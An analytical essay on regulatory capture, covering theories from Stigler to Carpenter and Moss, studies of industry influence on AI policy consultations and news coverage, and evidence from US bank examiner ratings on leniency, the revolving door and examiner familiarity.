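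Wagner stresses that information capture can happen to officials who are determined to resist it, even when firms are not trying to manipulate anybody. In older ideas of capture, by contrast, firms win officials over with favours or the promise of a job. She adds that under time pressure, even staff who joined an agency because they believed in its mission may be relieved to have the industry draft a regulation. Here information capture overlaps with Hall and Deardorff's subsidy, except that the industry has created some of the work it then helps with.

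### Influence that improves a rule

If firms shared useful information only in return for influence, a regulator that nobody could influence might know too little. *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) models this possibility. In the model, the industry captures the regulator through costly effort that shifts the regulator's preferences towards its own. Some of that effort produces only capture, while the rest also produces information that reduces uncertainty about the policy and so improves the rule.

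The industry has more reason to produce information if it might sway the regulator. An elected leader should therefore appoint a regulator who starts out more opposed to the industry than the leader is, and whom the industry can sway only through efforts that also provide information. This is better than appointing someone who shares the leader's views and cannot be influenced.

As an invented example, suppose the public's loss from a rule is the square of the distance between the regulator's aim and the public's, plus the remaining uncertainty. If a regulator immune to industry influence shares the public's aim but faces an uncertainty of 4, the loss is 4. Now suppose industry studies would cut the uncertainty to 1 but pull the regulator's aim one unit towards the industry. The loss is then 1 + 1, or 2, so the public gains from the influence. If the regulator had started one unit stricter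 than the public, the pull would bring their aims into line and the loss would be only 1. But if the regulator had started with the public's aim and the studies had pulled it two units, the loss would be 4 + 1, or 5, which is worse than with no studies.

An official in Tai's model can therefore end up with a more accurate risk assessment and less desire to act on it. Tai illustrates the model by comparing two SEC rules. The comparison shows that the logic can fit real cases, but not how often it does.

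Unlike Tai, Reiss expects firms to be more open with a friendly regulator than a strict one. Both could be right about different kinds of information. Trust may encourage a company to share what it already knows, while the chance to win over a strict official may persuade it to pay for new research.

### Who cites what in AI consultations

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in public comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for dockets, which are the public files on proposed rules or requests for information. They found 40 dockets from ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

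The dockets received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals. They also removed mass-campaign letters, unreadable files and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664 comments.

Commenters cite sources through links, footnotes or reference lists. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash separate instructions for each style and had it extract the citations and the sentences containing them. When they compared its output with comments they had marked up by hand, the model had found about 90% of the citing sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. They used simple rules where they could, such as whether an address ended in ".gov", and relied on Claude Opus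 5 and manual coding for many of the rest. They checked 623 of Claude's classifications and found that 620 were correct.

Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared groups at equal comment length. They also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. The table shows each group's citations as a multiple of businesses' citations.

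| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference |

Businesses mostly cited websites. In comments of equal length, they cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals, even though AI companies often call for "evidence-based" policy. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

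Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work most, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found this among food companies. But the practice was widespread, with 56% of the 779 commenters citing their own organisation at least once. The top 38, which accounted for 55% of all 3,817 self-citations, were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. If comments do carry a risk of information capture, they argue, it comes from a small set of organisations, in any sector, that keep introducing their own evidence.

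About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and this share did not differ clearly between the groups. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

The paper's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguishes "honest brokers", experts who widen the range of options for policymakers, from "issue advocates", who narrow it. Tran and colleagues class civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cited every type of source more often than businesses did. This label is generous, since a campaign group can cite many varied sources that all support the same position, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their citations.

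Their evidence against information capture is also weaker than it first appears. Wagner's theory concerns the volume of information, but the comparison is at equal length, so a company that submitted very long comments and followed them with calls and memoranda would not stand out. A company that cites few sources may still have a large informational advantage, because a claim based on unpublished internal tests needs no citation and may be harder for a regulator to check than one based on a journal article. The measure of self-citation works better for research papers than for the websites that businesses rely on, so it may miss some company material. Firms also speak through trade associations, which cited 1.7 times as many sources as the firms did.

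### Whether comments change rules

Many of the AI dockets have not produced a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the evidence had any effect. Research on other subjects has produced conflicting findings. Tran and colleagues write that early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors later used more data and found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses and other well-resourced commenters disproportionately influence final rules.

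Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 suggests that agencies are more independent of commenters. Roughly two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it left the rule's binding text unchanged. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their own policy.

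Love's and Yackee's findings can both be true, because an agency can reject most of what businesses ask for and still give them more than it gives anyone else. But Love's work does show that researchers should not treat a citation in a final rule as a sign of influence. In *Failure to Capture*, Scheffler objects more broadly that the literature contains little about how large business influence is, so it does not justify the common belief that business controls rulemaking.

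A larger study of the SEC helps show when influence might occur. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker describe using a language model to code more than 65,000 comment letters on 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024. They compared some 395,000 stated positions with the SEC's text. Firms agreed with the proposed text 64% of the time and retail investors (ordinary members of the public) 39%. After controlling for the question at issue, the researchers found that firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter to agree with a proposal. For provisions the SEC went on to adopt, the advantage was only about 1.2 points. Retail investors' views matched the outcome mainly when the SEC dropped a provision.

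Firms' advantage was largest in the draft, before the formal comment period began. Firms may have persuaded the SEC early, or the SEC may have independently reached conclusions they liked. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7.2 points more likely to agree with the proposed text, and meetings accompanied 15% of firms' responses, compared with 1% of retail investors'. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker do not claim that the letters or meetings caused the agreement, or that the SEC is captured.

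Comment files omit much of this earlier contact. A list of meetings may show that a company visited an agency, but not necessarily which test results it presented or left out, and a phone call may leave no public record. Even when a rule matches a comment letter, the match doesn't show whether officials changed their assessment of the risk or only what they were willing to allow. In AI, important evidence can reach governments without entering a docket, as Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview did.

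## Regulatory capture: definition, forms and proof

Critics often call an agency captured when its rules match what the industry wanted. The idea goes back to two 1950s studies of US commissions, by the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein. Both relied on Olney's letter. Bernstein described a life cycle in which a commission starts out vigorous and comes to side with its industry as it ages.

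In 1971 the economist George Stigler went further. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes his claim that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". On this view the industry obtains regulation for its own purposes from the start, so capture isn't a later failure of the agency. Stigler's examples were occupational licensing and state limits on truck weights, both set mostly by legislatures rather than agencies. In Carpenter and Moss's reading, he saw capture as a reason to weaken or abolish regulation.

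Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, draws on a 1985 history by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk to argue that the theory helped persuade politicians of both US parties to remove limits on competition in air travel, trucking and long-distance telephone calls. The heads of the commissions that critics attacked most harshly came to accept the criticism and began the reforms themselves. The industries put up surprisingly little resistance.

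The evidence was weaker than this success suggests. Roger Noll, another economist, warned that Stigler's way of inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects comes close to circular reasoning, because every regulation redistributes income and anyone who looks for winners will find them. Similarly, in Carpenter's 2004 model of drug approval, even a neutral agency could favour large firms.

### Carpenter and Moss's definition

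After the 2008 financial crisis and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, commentators on the left and right again blamed regulatory capture, usually without much proof. Carpenter and Moss responded with a stricter definition. Under it, regulation is captured when it "is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to serve the firms it covers, and when those firms intended this and acted to bring it about.

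The definition covers both the law and how officials apply it, so an agency that stops enforcing a good rule may be captured. A single favour is not enough to count as capture. A benefit to industry is not enough either, since it could be a coincidence, a mistake or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Carpenter and Moss refer to industry for convenience, but accept that a trade union or a group of activists could also capture a regulator.

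They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the public's gains from regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced both the policy and the agency.

Suppose a safety rule would give the public $100 million a year in benefits and cost $40 million, a net gain of $60 million. If the industry wins exemptions that cut the benefits to $70 million and the cost to $30 million, the net gain falls to $40 million, which is weak capture. If the exemptions instead cut the benefits to $10 million and the cost to $25 million, the public loses $15 million a year, which is strong capture. The regulator's motives do not affect this classification. Even if an official cares only about pleasing the industry, the capture is weak as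 long as the public still gains from the rule.

Carpenter and Moss expect weak capture to be fairly common. If they are right, Stigler's remedy would usually do harm. In the example, abolishing the weakly captured rule would cost the public $40 million a year, while repairing it could gain up to $20 million.

### Three standards of proof

Anyone who alleges capture should, according to Carpenter and Moss, do three things:

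- offer a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

They do not choose a model of the public interest themselves. One candidate is what democratic majorities repeatedly decide, and another is a cost-benefit calculation from welfare economics.

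Whether an agency counts as captured can depend on how the public interest is defined. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill, looked like an obvious example of capture because some of its officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts from companies. But Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach summarises, found broad public support for the agency's emphasis on producing energy. When the agency hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to drilling, it was carrying out its mandate. If the public interest is what the majority wants, the agency did not depart from it. A cost-benefit calculation might give a different answer, depending on how likely a large spill seemed at the time.

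Other allegations of capture fail because the evidence does not show that the industry wanted the regulator's decision. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and later scholars argued that established broadcasters had wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the historical record and found that radio engineers, manufacturers and amateurs had opposed the expansion. The broadcasters were divided, and some were its strongest supporters.

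US mine safety shows how hard it is to establish why enforcement weakens. Enforcement tends to tighten after a fatal accident and then relax, which critics attribute to the mining companies' power over the regulator. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer suggest that the agency is instead responding to elections and public shock, and that voters who choose a pro-business government get milder enforcement. On their account, the changes in enforcement would reflect political direction rather than capture.

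Hardly any case meets all three standards. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complain that researchers more often show only that an agency's decisions correlate with what the industry wanted. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which US routes until Congress deregulated the industry, probably comes closest to meeting all three, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive.

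### Rewards, careers, threats and culture

The most familiar way for firms to influence officials is material reward, from illegal bribes to lawful campaign donations. The prospect of a job in the industry can have a similar effect, because an official may not want to offend a future employer. Firms can also use threats. A regulator that wants to protect the public may still drop an investigation if it expects the company to sue or complain to powerful politicians.

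Rewards and threats can change a regulator's stance without changing its belief about how dangerous a product is, while cultural capture can change the belief itself. The legal scholar James Kwak developed this idea to explain why US regulators had deregulated finance before 2008 (*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*). In the passages that ProMarket quotes, he argues that the financial sector won over federal agencies partly "by convincing them that financial deregulation was in the public interest".

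Kwak describes three channels:

- **Identity.** Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they regard as members of their own group. An official who used to work at a bank may still think of bankers as colleagues.
- **Status.** They are more likely to defer to people whose social, economic or intellectual standing they consider higher than their own.
- **Relationships.** They are more likely to agree with people they know, out of sympathy or because they want to avoid an unpleasant meeting.

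None of this requires a payment or a threat, and the official may not notice it, which makes it hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, and that little data is collected on things like whose children go to school together. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hardest part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official who relaxed the rules on derivatives may have been swayed by spending too much time with bankers, or may always have believed in free markets.

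### Blocking rivals and weakening protection

Huntington, Bernstein and Stigler worried mainly about regulation that protected established firms from competitors. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and contrast it with corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than lawmakers intended or the public interest requires. As a possible example of corrosive capture, they mention two federal banking agencies that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised.

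The two forms of capture can call for opposite remedies. Repealing a rule may remove an entry barrier, but under corrosive capture it would give firms the weaker regulation they want. The two forms also tend to bias risk assessments in opposite directions, because exaggerating a danger helps to justify a barrier and understating it helps to justify a weaker rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that cultural influence mostly weakens rules. All the firms in an industry can agree to ask for lower costs, whereas a barrier helps some of them and hurts others.

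The Food and Drug Administration shows that an agency can be open to one form of capture and not the other. Carpenter found that the older theory of industry protection did not fit the agency. But he is more sympathetic to the claim that its reliance on drug companies' fees let the industry shape the debate about how to review drugs, and that reviews became hurried and lax.

Critics who publicly allege capture in AI have usually accused large developers of seeking licences that start-ups could not afford, as a barrier to entry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that this is the developers' usual strategy, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, although they have exploited existing rules. It expects a central AI regulator to also face pressure from groups whose incomes AI may threaten, including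 lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry.

### Does capture require intent?

Suppose bank supervisors and bankers become friends through years of meetings, and the supervisors come to think the banks are safer than they are. If no bank planned this, it is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, although the depositors are in just as much danger. According to Wallach, Kwak accepts that cultural capture may not meet the definition but insists that it is pervasive and worth studying.

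Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to capture that works by shaping how officials think as they do to other forms. The official need not be aware of the influence, but the firms must have sought it deliberately and the public must have lost by it. They acknowledge that this standard may lead researchers to miss real cases, but argue that over-diagnosis is currently far more common.

Their own book supports that answer. In one chapter, Susan Webb Yackee infers that business captured rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation because it took part heavily and consistently influenced the rules. Wallach objects that she never says what the public interest required, and that her data cannot separate capture from "business winning arguments legitimately". He adds that an accusation of capture lets critics dismiss opponents without explaining what is wrong with the policy.

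The reply works better as a rule for making accusations than as a guide to protecting an agency. Saying that an industry captured its regulator is an accusation, so it is reasonable to demand proof of intent. But an agency that wants accurate risk assessments has to worry about the friendly supervisors whether or not anyone planned the friendships, because their change of mind is drift either way.

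### What experts say about AI companies

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on US AI policy. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, researchers, and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The team contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. The counts below come from the paper and its published abstract.

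| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence through researchers and their funding | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
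| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

As examples of agenda-setting, interviewees mentioned the argument that the US must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China, and companies' voluntary safety policies, which can become the template for later rules. On status, they described politicians who wanted to be seen with a "cool tech CEO", and executives who suggested that only people who build AI understand it well enough to judge its dangers. But none of the interviewees thought that officials identified with the AI industry as Kwak believes financial regulators did with theirs.

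Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors. One thought developers did not yet have this aim because their products were not commercially successful, a reason that quickly became outdated. Another said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

By Carpenter and Moss's standards, the interviews are evidence of industry action but weaker evidence of the other elements of capture. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and Wei and colleagues decline to choose among them, so there is no agreed public interest to measure policy against. The study does not show a shift in policy either. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and there was little binding regulation to capture.

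The counts also record only how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much effect it had, and the list that the researchers supplied may have prompted some answers. A think-tank researcher would be unlikely to hear about threats made in private, so the zero in the table is weak evidence that companies do not make them.

### Counting patterns in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and drew on earlier research to compile a list of 27 patterns, which they call mechanisms. These include lobbying, the revolving door, retaliation against whistleblowers and playing down risks. The team then coded 100 articles and found 249 instances.

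Only 75 of the 100 articles came from a systematic search. The team started with 24,629 Google News results from the periods around four events: the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They kept only Reuters stories, filtered them by title and drew a sample. The other 25 articles, which differ a great deal from these 75, came from a private forum where researchers shared news, and the team deliberately chose stories about regulation and capture.

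| | 25 forum articles | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles reporting lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles reporting a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

The most common category was influence on public debate and knowledge, such as hyping the technology or sponsoring research. Next came "elusion of law", meaning conduct against the letter or spirit of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Lobbying barely appears in the Reuters sample, although it came second in the interviews that Wei and colleagues held a few months into the same period. The most likely explanation is that companies argue in public but lobby in private, so a count of news reports reflects what journalists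 can see more than what influences officials.

The coding involved a lot of judgement. Two members of the team read each article independently. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and no patterns in common for 35. They then settled the disagreements together and dropped any label they could not agree on. This removes careless errors, but another team might settle the same cases differently.

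Some of the patterns on this list are not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company that breaks copyright law is disobeying a rule, which is different from redirecting the people who make or enforce it. The list also includes governments that repeat an industry's arguments, but a government may do so because it found the arguments convincing or wanted economic growth all along.

Birhane and colleagues document a good deal of industry conduct, which goes some way towards meeting the standard of action and intent. But they write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and it cannot link the patterns to regulatory outcomes. On the public interest they cite surveys, including one in which 72% of British respondents said that stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. That could be the start of a model based on what majorities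 want, but it does not establish which rules would serve the public. The coding also does not compare any policy before and after the industry acted. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture by AI companies as an emergency therefore depends on much more than the 249 instances.

### Safety research as an argument against rules

AI companies can also use their own safety work to resist regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) applies the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that avoids existing laws and efforts to change future ones.

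Their examples of avoidance include federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices so that the company never gathers the data in one place. The method can protect privacy. In 2021 Google also told the EU that showing compliance with the draft AI Act's dataset requirements would be impossible for some systems trained in such ways.

The main example of efforts to change future law is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Several developers have promised to add particular safeguards if tests show that a model is dangerous enough. Anthropic describes such tests as "strong evidence" of what a model can do. But in a 2024 letter about a proposed California law, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the science of testing was still young and called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had likewise urged the US government in 2023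 to help the science mature. Yew and Judge see a loop in which the tests are rigorous enough to justify voluntary promises but never mature enough to justify binding rules. Research funded partly by the companies then strengthens both claims.

Both halves can be true, because a test may be good enough for a company to act on as a precaution and still be too crude to write into a statute that takes years to amend. Yew and Judge show that firms have used these arguments and stood to gain from them. They do not argue that the safety techniques fail to protect people, and they leave companies' motives largely to inference.

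The evidence here comes closest to showing a policy shift on open-source software. Google asked the EU to leave it out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except high-risk systems and some others. Carpenter and Moss consider this kind of correlation between a request and a law insufficient to prove capture.

One of their examples concerns what officials believed rather than what they permitted. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a set of written principles, "ensures" that the AI obeys them. No training method can guarantee that. The unit may simply have repeated the company's description, which would be drift on a small scale, or it may have run its own tests and overstated the results. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the unit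 thought beforehand and what evidence it had seen.

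## Evidence from bank examiners on careers, familiarity and resources

Outsiders seldom know how officials judged a risk before and after dealing with a company. US bank supervision is a partial exception, because examiners give each bank a numerical risk rating and different examiners take turns rating the same bank. Researchers can compare two ratings of the same bank and then check what happened to it.

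The number is called a CAMELS rating, an acronym of its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A 1 or 2 means examiners have few concerns, while a 3 or worse brings closer oversight. The rating also affects what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches. An examiner who thinks a bank is weak may hesitate to give it a 3 because of these consequences, so the rating is not purely an assessment of risk.

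### One bank, two examiners

US banks can choose between a state and a national charter, and so to some extent choose their supervisor. A simple comparison of agencies would therefore mix differences in strictness with differences between the banks that chose them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law meant to reduce red tape. Under the law, state and federal examiners take turns examining state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18 months. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve or from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Because the turns follow a fixed schedule, a bank's health doesn't affect which examiner comes next.

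The study covers 6,626 banks and about 45,000 ratings from 1996 to 2010. Banks stay in the rotation only if their last rating was a 1 or 2. Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 of a grade worse on average than state examiners did, which is equivalent to marking down about one bank in ten by a full grade. The gap was widest for management, the part of the rating that leaves the most room for judgement.

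Federal examiners issued 62% of the 5,946 downgrades and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as downgrading almost twice as often as state examiners, though the ratio is about 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for the serious ones. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, so they were partly reversing the federal downgrades.

Lenient state ratings were associated with later trouble at banks. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider in states whose bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. Individual banks whose past gap was one standard deviation larger were 40% more likely to become "problem banks".

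The result for individual banks is partly circular, because a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5. The comparison between states uses actual failures, but a local slump could have caused both the failures and the leniency. Agarwal and colleagues accept that interpreting these patterns as causal would require further assumptions.

### Why state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations: state officials care more about the local economy, they lack money and skilled staff, or the banks have corrupted or captured them. The table shows how much the gap widened when each factor changed by one standard deviation.

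| Change in the state or bank | Gap between federal and state ratings |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% wider |
| Larger bank | About 30% wider |
| Fewer examiners leaving for jobs in finance | About 25% wider |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% wider |
| Less spending on training examiners | About 10% wider |
| More convictions of officials for corruption | No clear difference |

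Local unemployment had the largest effect. An official who fears for local jobs may put off a downgrade that would make a bank lend less or merge with one from out of state. Banks benefit from such delays without having to lobby for them. The evidence on resources is weaker. The training result was only marginally significant, and neither the size of a department's budget nor its number of examiners made a clear difference. States with more experienced examiners were somewhat stricter.

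To test the effect of the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate, the researchers used online CVs to work out what share of each state's examiners later found jobs in finance. The states with the highest shares were the toughest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were going easy on future employers.

The paper goes too far when it says at one point that this refutes the revolving-door explanation. It also uses the same measure as a sign of examiners' ability, on the grounds that banks hire good people. A state with able staff could be strict on average even if some of its examiners did favours for a particular bank. The leniency towards large banks is also hard to interpret, because large banks pay higher supervisory fees, employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch to a national charter.

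### The state supervisors' objections

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) attacked an earlier draft of Agarwal and colleagues' paper in a letter to the researchers. It argued that state and federal examiners consult each other constantly, especially before a downgrade, and that they settle the rating together in joint examinations. This describes the process fairly but is a poor defence, because consultation should bring state and federal ratings closer together, hiding a gap rather than creating one. Agarwal and colleagues also report that their results hold when they exclude the larger banks that state and federal examiners examine jointly.

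The letter also corrected the draft's statement that ratings do not change between examinations. CSBS said supervisors had often downgraded banks between examinations during the financial crisis, and the 2013 version says only that such changes are rare. Some doubt therefore remains about who was responsible for downgrades in the crisis years.

In a news article reposted on Sumit Agarwal's website, state regulators complained that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the parties in the comparison. The concern is reasonable, but the gap was almost identical when the federal examiner came from the FDIC, which employed none of the four.

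In the draft that the state supervisors had read, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. CSBS replied, correctly, that Agarwal and colleagues had no evidence for this, and they found none in the later version.

CSBS's most important objection was that the researchers assumed the harsher rating was correct. The rotation shows that two sets of officials disagree, but not which is right.

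Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, come closer to an answer by following the banks through the financial crisis. For some banks in the rotation, a federal examiner was due in the 18 months after Lehman Brothers failed. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 3.4%. It also made failing banks close about a year sooner and reduced the deposit insurance fund's losses on them by about 9% of their assets, compared with an average loss of 23%. Stricter supervision also reduced lending. Agarwal and colleagues had found no effect on loan growth, but they studied a mostly calm period.

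Supervisors decide when to close a bank, and all but 28 of the 557 commercial bank failures since 2000 fell on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day. The extra failures therefore do not prove that strict examiners judged the banks more accurately. The smaller losses are better evidence that state examiners waited too long, although Correia and colleagues note that strict supervisors probably also closed some healthier banks, which would reduce losses too. Tomy (2026), in a conference discussion of the paper, points out that it cannot establish how strict supervision ought to be, since strictness also reduces the credit available to borrowers. The findings weaken CSBS's objection but do not refute it.

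### Going easy on a future employer, or showing off

There are two opposing theories of how the hope of a job in banking affects officials. Under the "quid pro quo" theory, officials go easy on banks that might hire them. Under the "regulatory schooling" theory, they favour strict enforcement or complicated rules, because mastering these makes them more valuable to banks later.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested the theories using CVs from a professional networking site for about 34,000 current and former employees of US bank regulators. They measured enforcement by counting the most severe orders, such as those that can lead to a bank's closure, for each agency, state and year. Slightly more officials moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense, whereas fewer should have moved if officials were trading leniency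 for jobs. Hiring by the regulators also rose, by about six times as much.

Both results fit the schooling theory, but they also have a simpler explanation. A bank under a severe order needs people who understand such orders, and an agency that issues many of them needs more staff. Departures could therefore rise with enforcement even if some officials had favoured their next employer. Lucca and colleagues call their own test naive and say it cannot rule out distortions at a finer level. They cite a 1986 study by Cohen of individual members of the US Federal Communications Commission, which found that commissioners who later joined the industry had voted in its favour more often in their last year of service.

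The bank data count against the idea that the revolving door makes whole agencies lenient, but Cohen's study suggests that it can still influence individuals. The schooling theory, if true, would not be reassuring either, because it would give officials a reason to exaggerate dangers.

Lucca and colleagues' data are more informative about how long regulators keep their staff. About 88% of those who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined in 2008. People with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree stayed about two years less than others, and the median stay was six years. Staff also left for the private sector more often in booms, when risks may be building up.

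These figures complicate the case for strict limits on later employment. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the financial crisis, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated, according to PBS. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, Lucca and colleagues caution that limiting such moves could make it even harder to attract and keep able people. If the tougher states in the rotation study did have better examiners, a ban that deterred good applicants could make supervision more lenient.

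### Distance and long acquaintance

Olney expected regulators to adopt the industry's view as they became familiar with the industry, whereas in Carpenter's model of drug approval, familiarity makes an agency better informed. Studies of how close examiners are to banks mostly support Carpenter's idea, though the effects are small.

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, analysed 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (the parent firms of banks) from 2005 to 2023. They used a model to predict each rating from earlier ratings, financial figures and market data, then measured how far the examiner's rating differed from the prediction. The model explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings.

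Examiners based more than 50 miles from a bank gave ratings 0.033 of a grade closer to the prediction than examiners based nearer did. On-site examinations departed from the prediction by 0.027 of a grade more than remote ones, mainly at privately held banks, about which the public knows less. These differences equal 15% and 12% of the average departure. Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that examiners learn things by being close to a bank that aren't in the figures.

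These departures can go in either direction, so they do not show whether nearby examiners are stricter or softer. Tomy adds that they contain measurement error and the effect of anything the model leaves out. A 2021 study by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, cited by Beyhaghi and colleagues, gives better evidence on the direction. When supervisory offices closed and examiners were further from their banks, oversight weakened and the banks took more risk. If closeness mainly made examiners indulgent, oversight should have become stricter and the banks should have taken less risk.

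The date of an examination mattered far more than the examiner's distance from the bank. Relative to the model, ratings were 0.28 of a grade too lenient at one point in the financial crisis and 0.08 too strict in 2014, a swing about eleven times the effect of distance. They became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. Beyhaghi and colleagues describe examiners as permissive in booms and strict after crises, but ratings were most lenient during the crisis. Examiners may have been slow to react as banks' finances collapsed, or unwilling to make matters worse. The model already allows for each bank's published figures, so they alone cannot explain a swing of this size.

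A bank's rating also depends on which examiner it draws. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,272 lead examiners and 13,020 examinations. It estimates that a healthy bank that should receive a 2 has a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse purely because of the examiner. About half the weight in the overall rating goes to the examiner's view of management.

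That judgement can be valuable. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, its examiners had given it a 2 on every part except management, where a 3 lowered the overall rating to 3. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, finds that the discretionary part of ratings predicts later deterioration better than a simple model of hard data does. But too much discretion adds disagreement without information, and moderate limits on the weight of subjective parts make ratings more accurate.

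None of these studies measures what happens when one examiner stays with the same bank for years, and rotation makes this difficult to observe. Evidence from auditing suggests that long acquaintance need not lead to leniency. Bhat, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning*, found that banks set aside more money for bad loans the longer the same audit partner had worked with them, especially at publicly traded and small bank holding companies. They suggest this was because the partners had come to know their clients better. Auditors are not examiners, but banks pay their auditors, so one might have expected auditors to be more lenient than examiners.

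### Assessing a handful of AI developers

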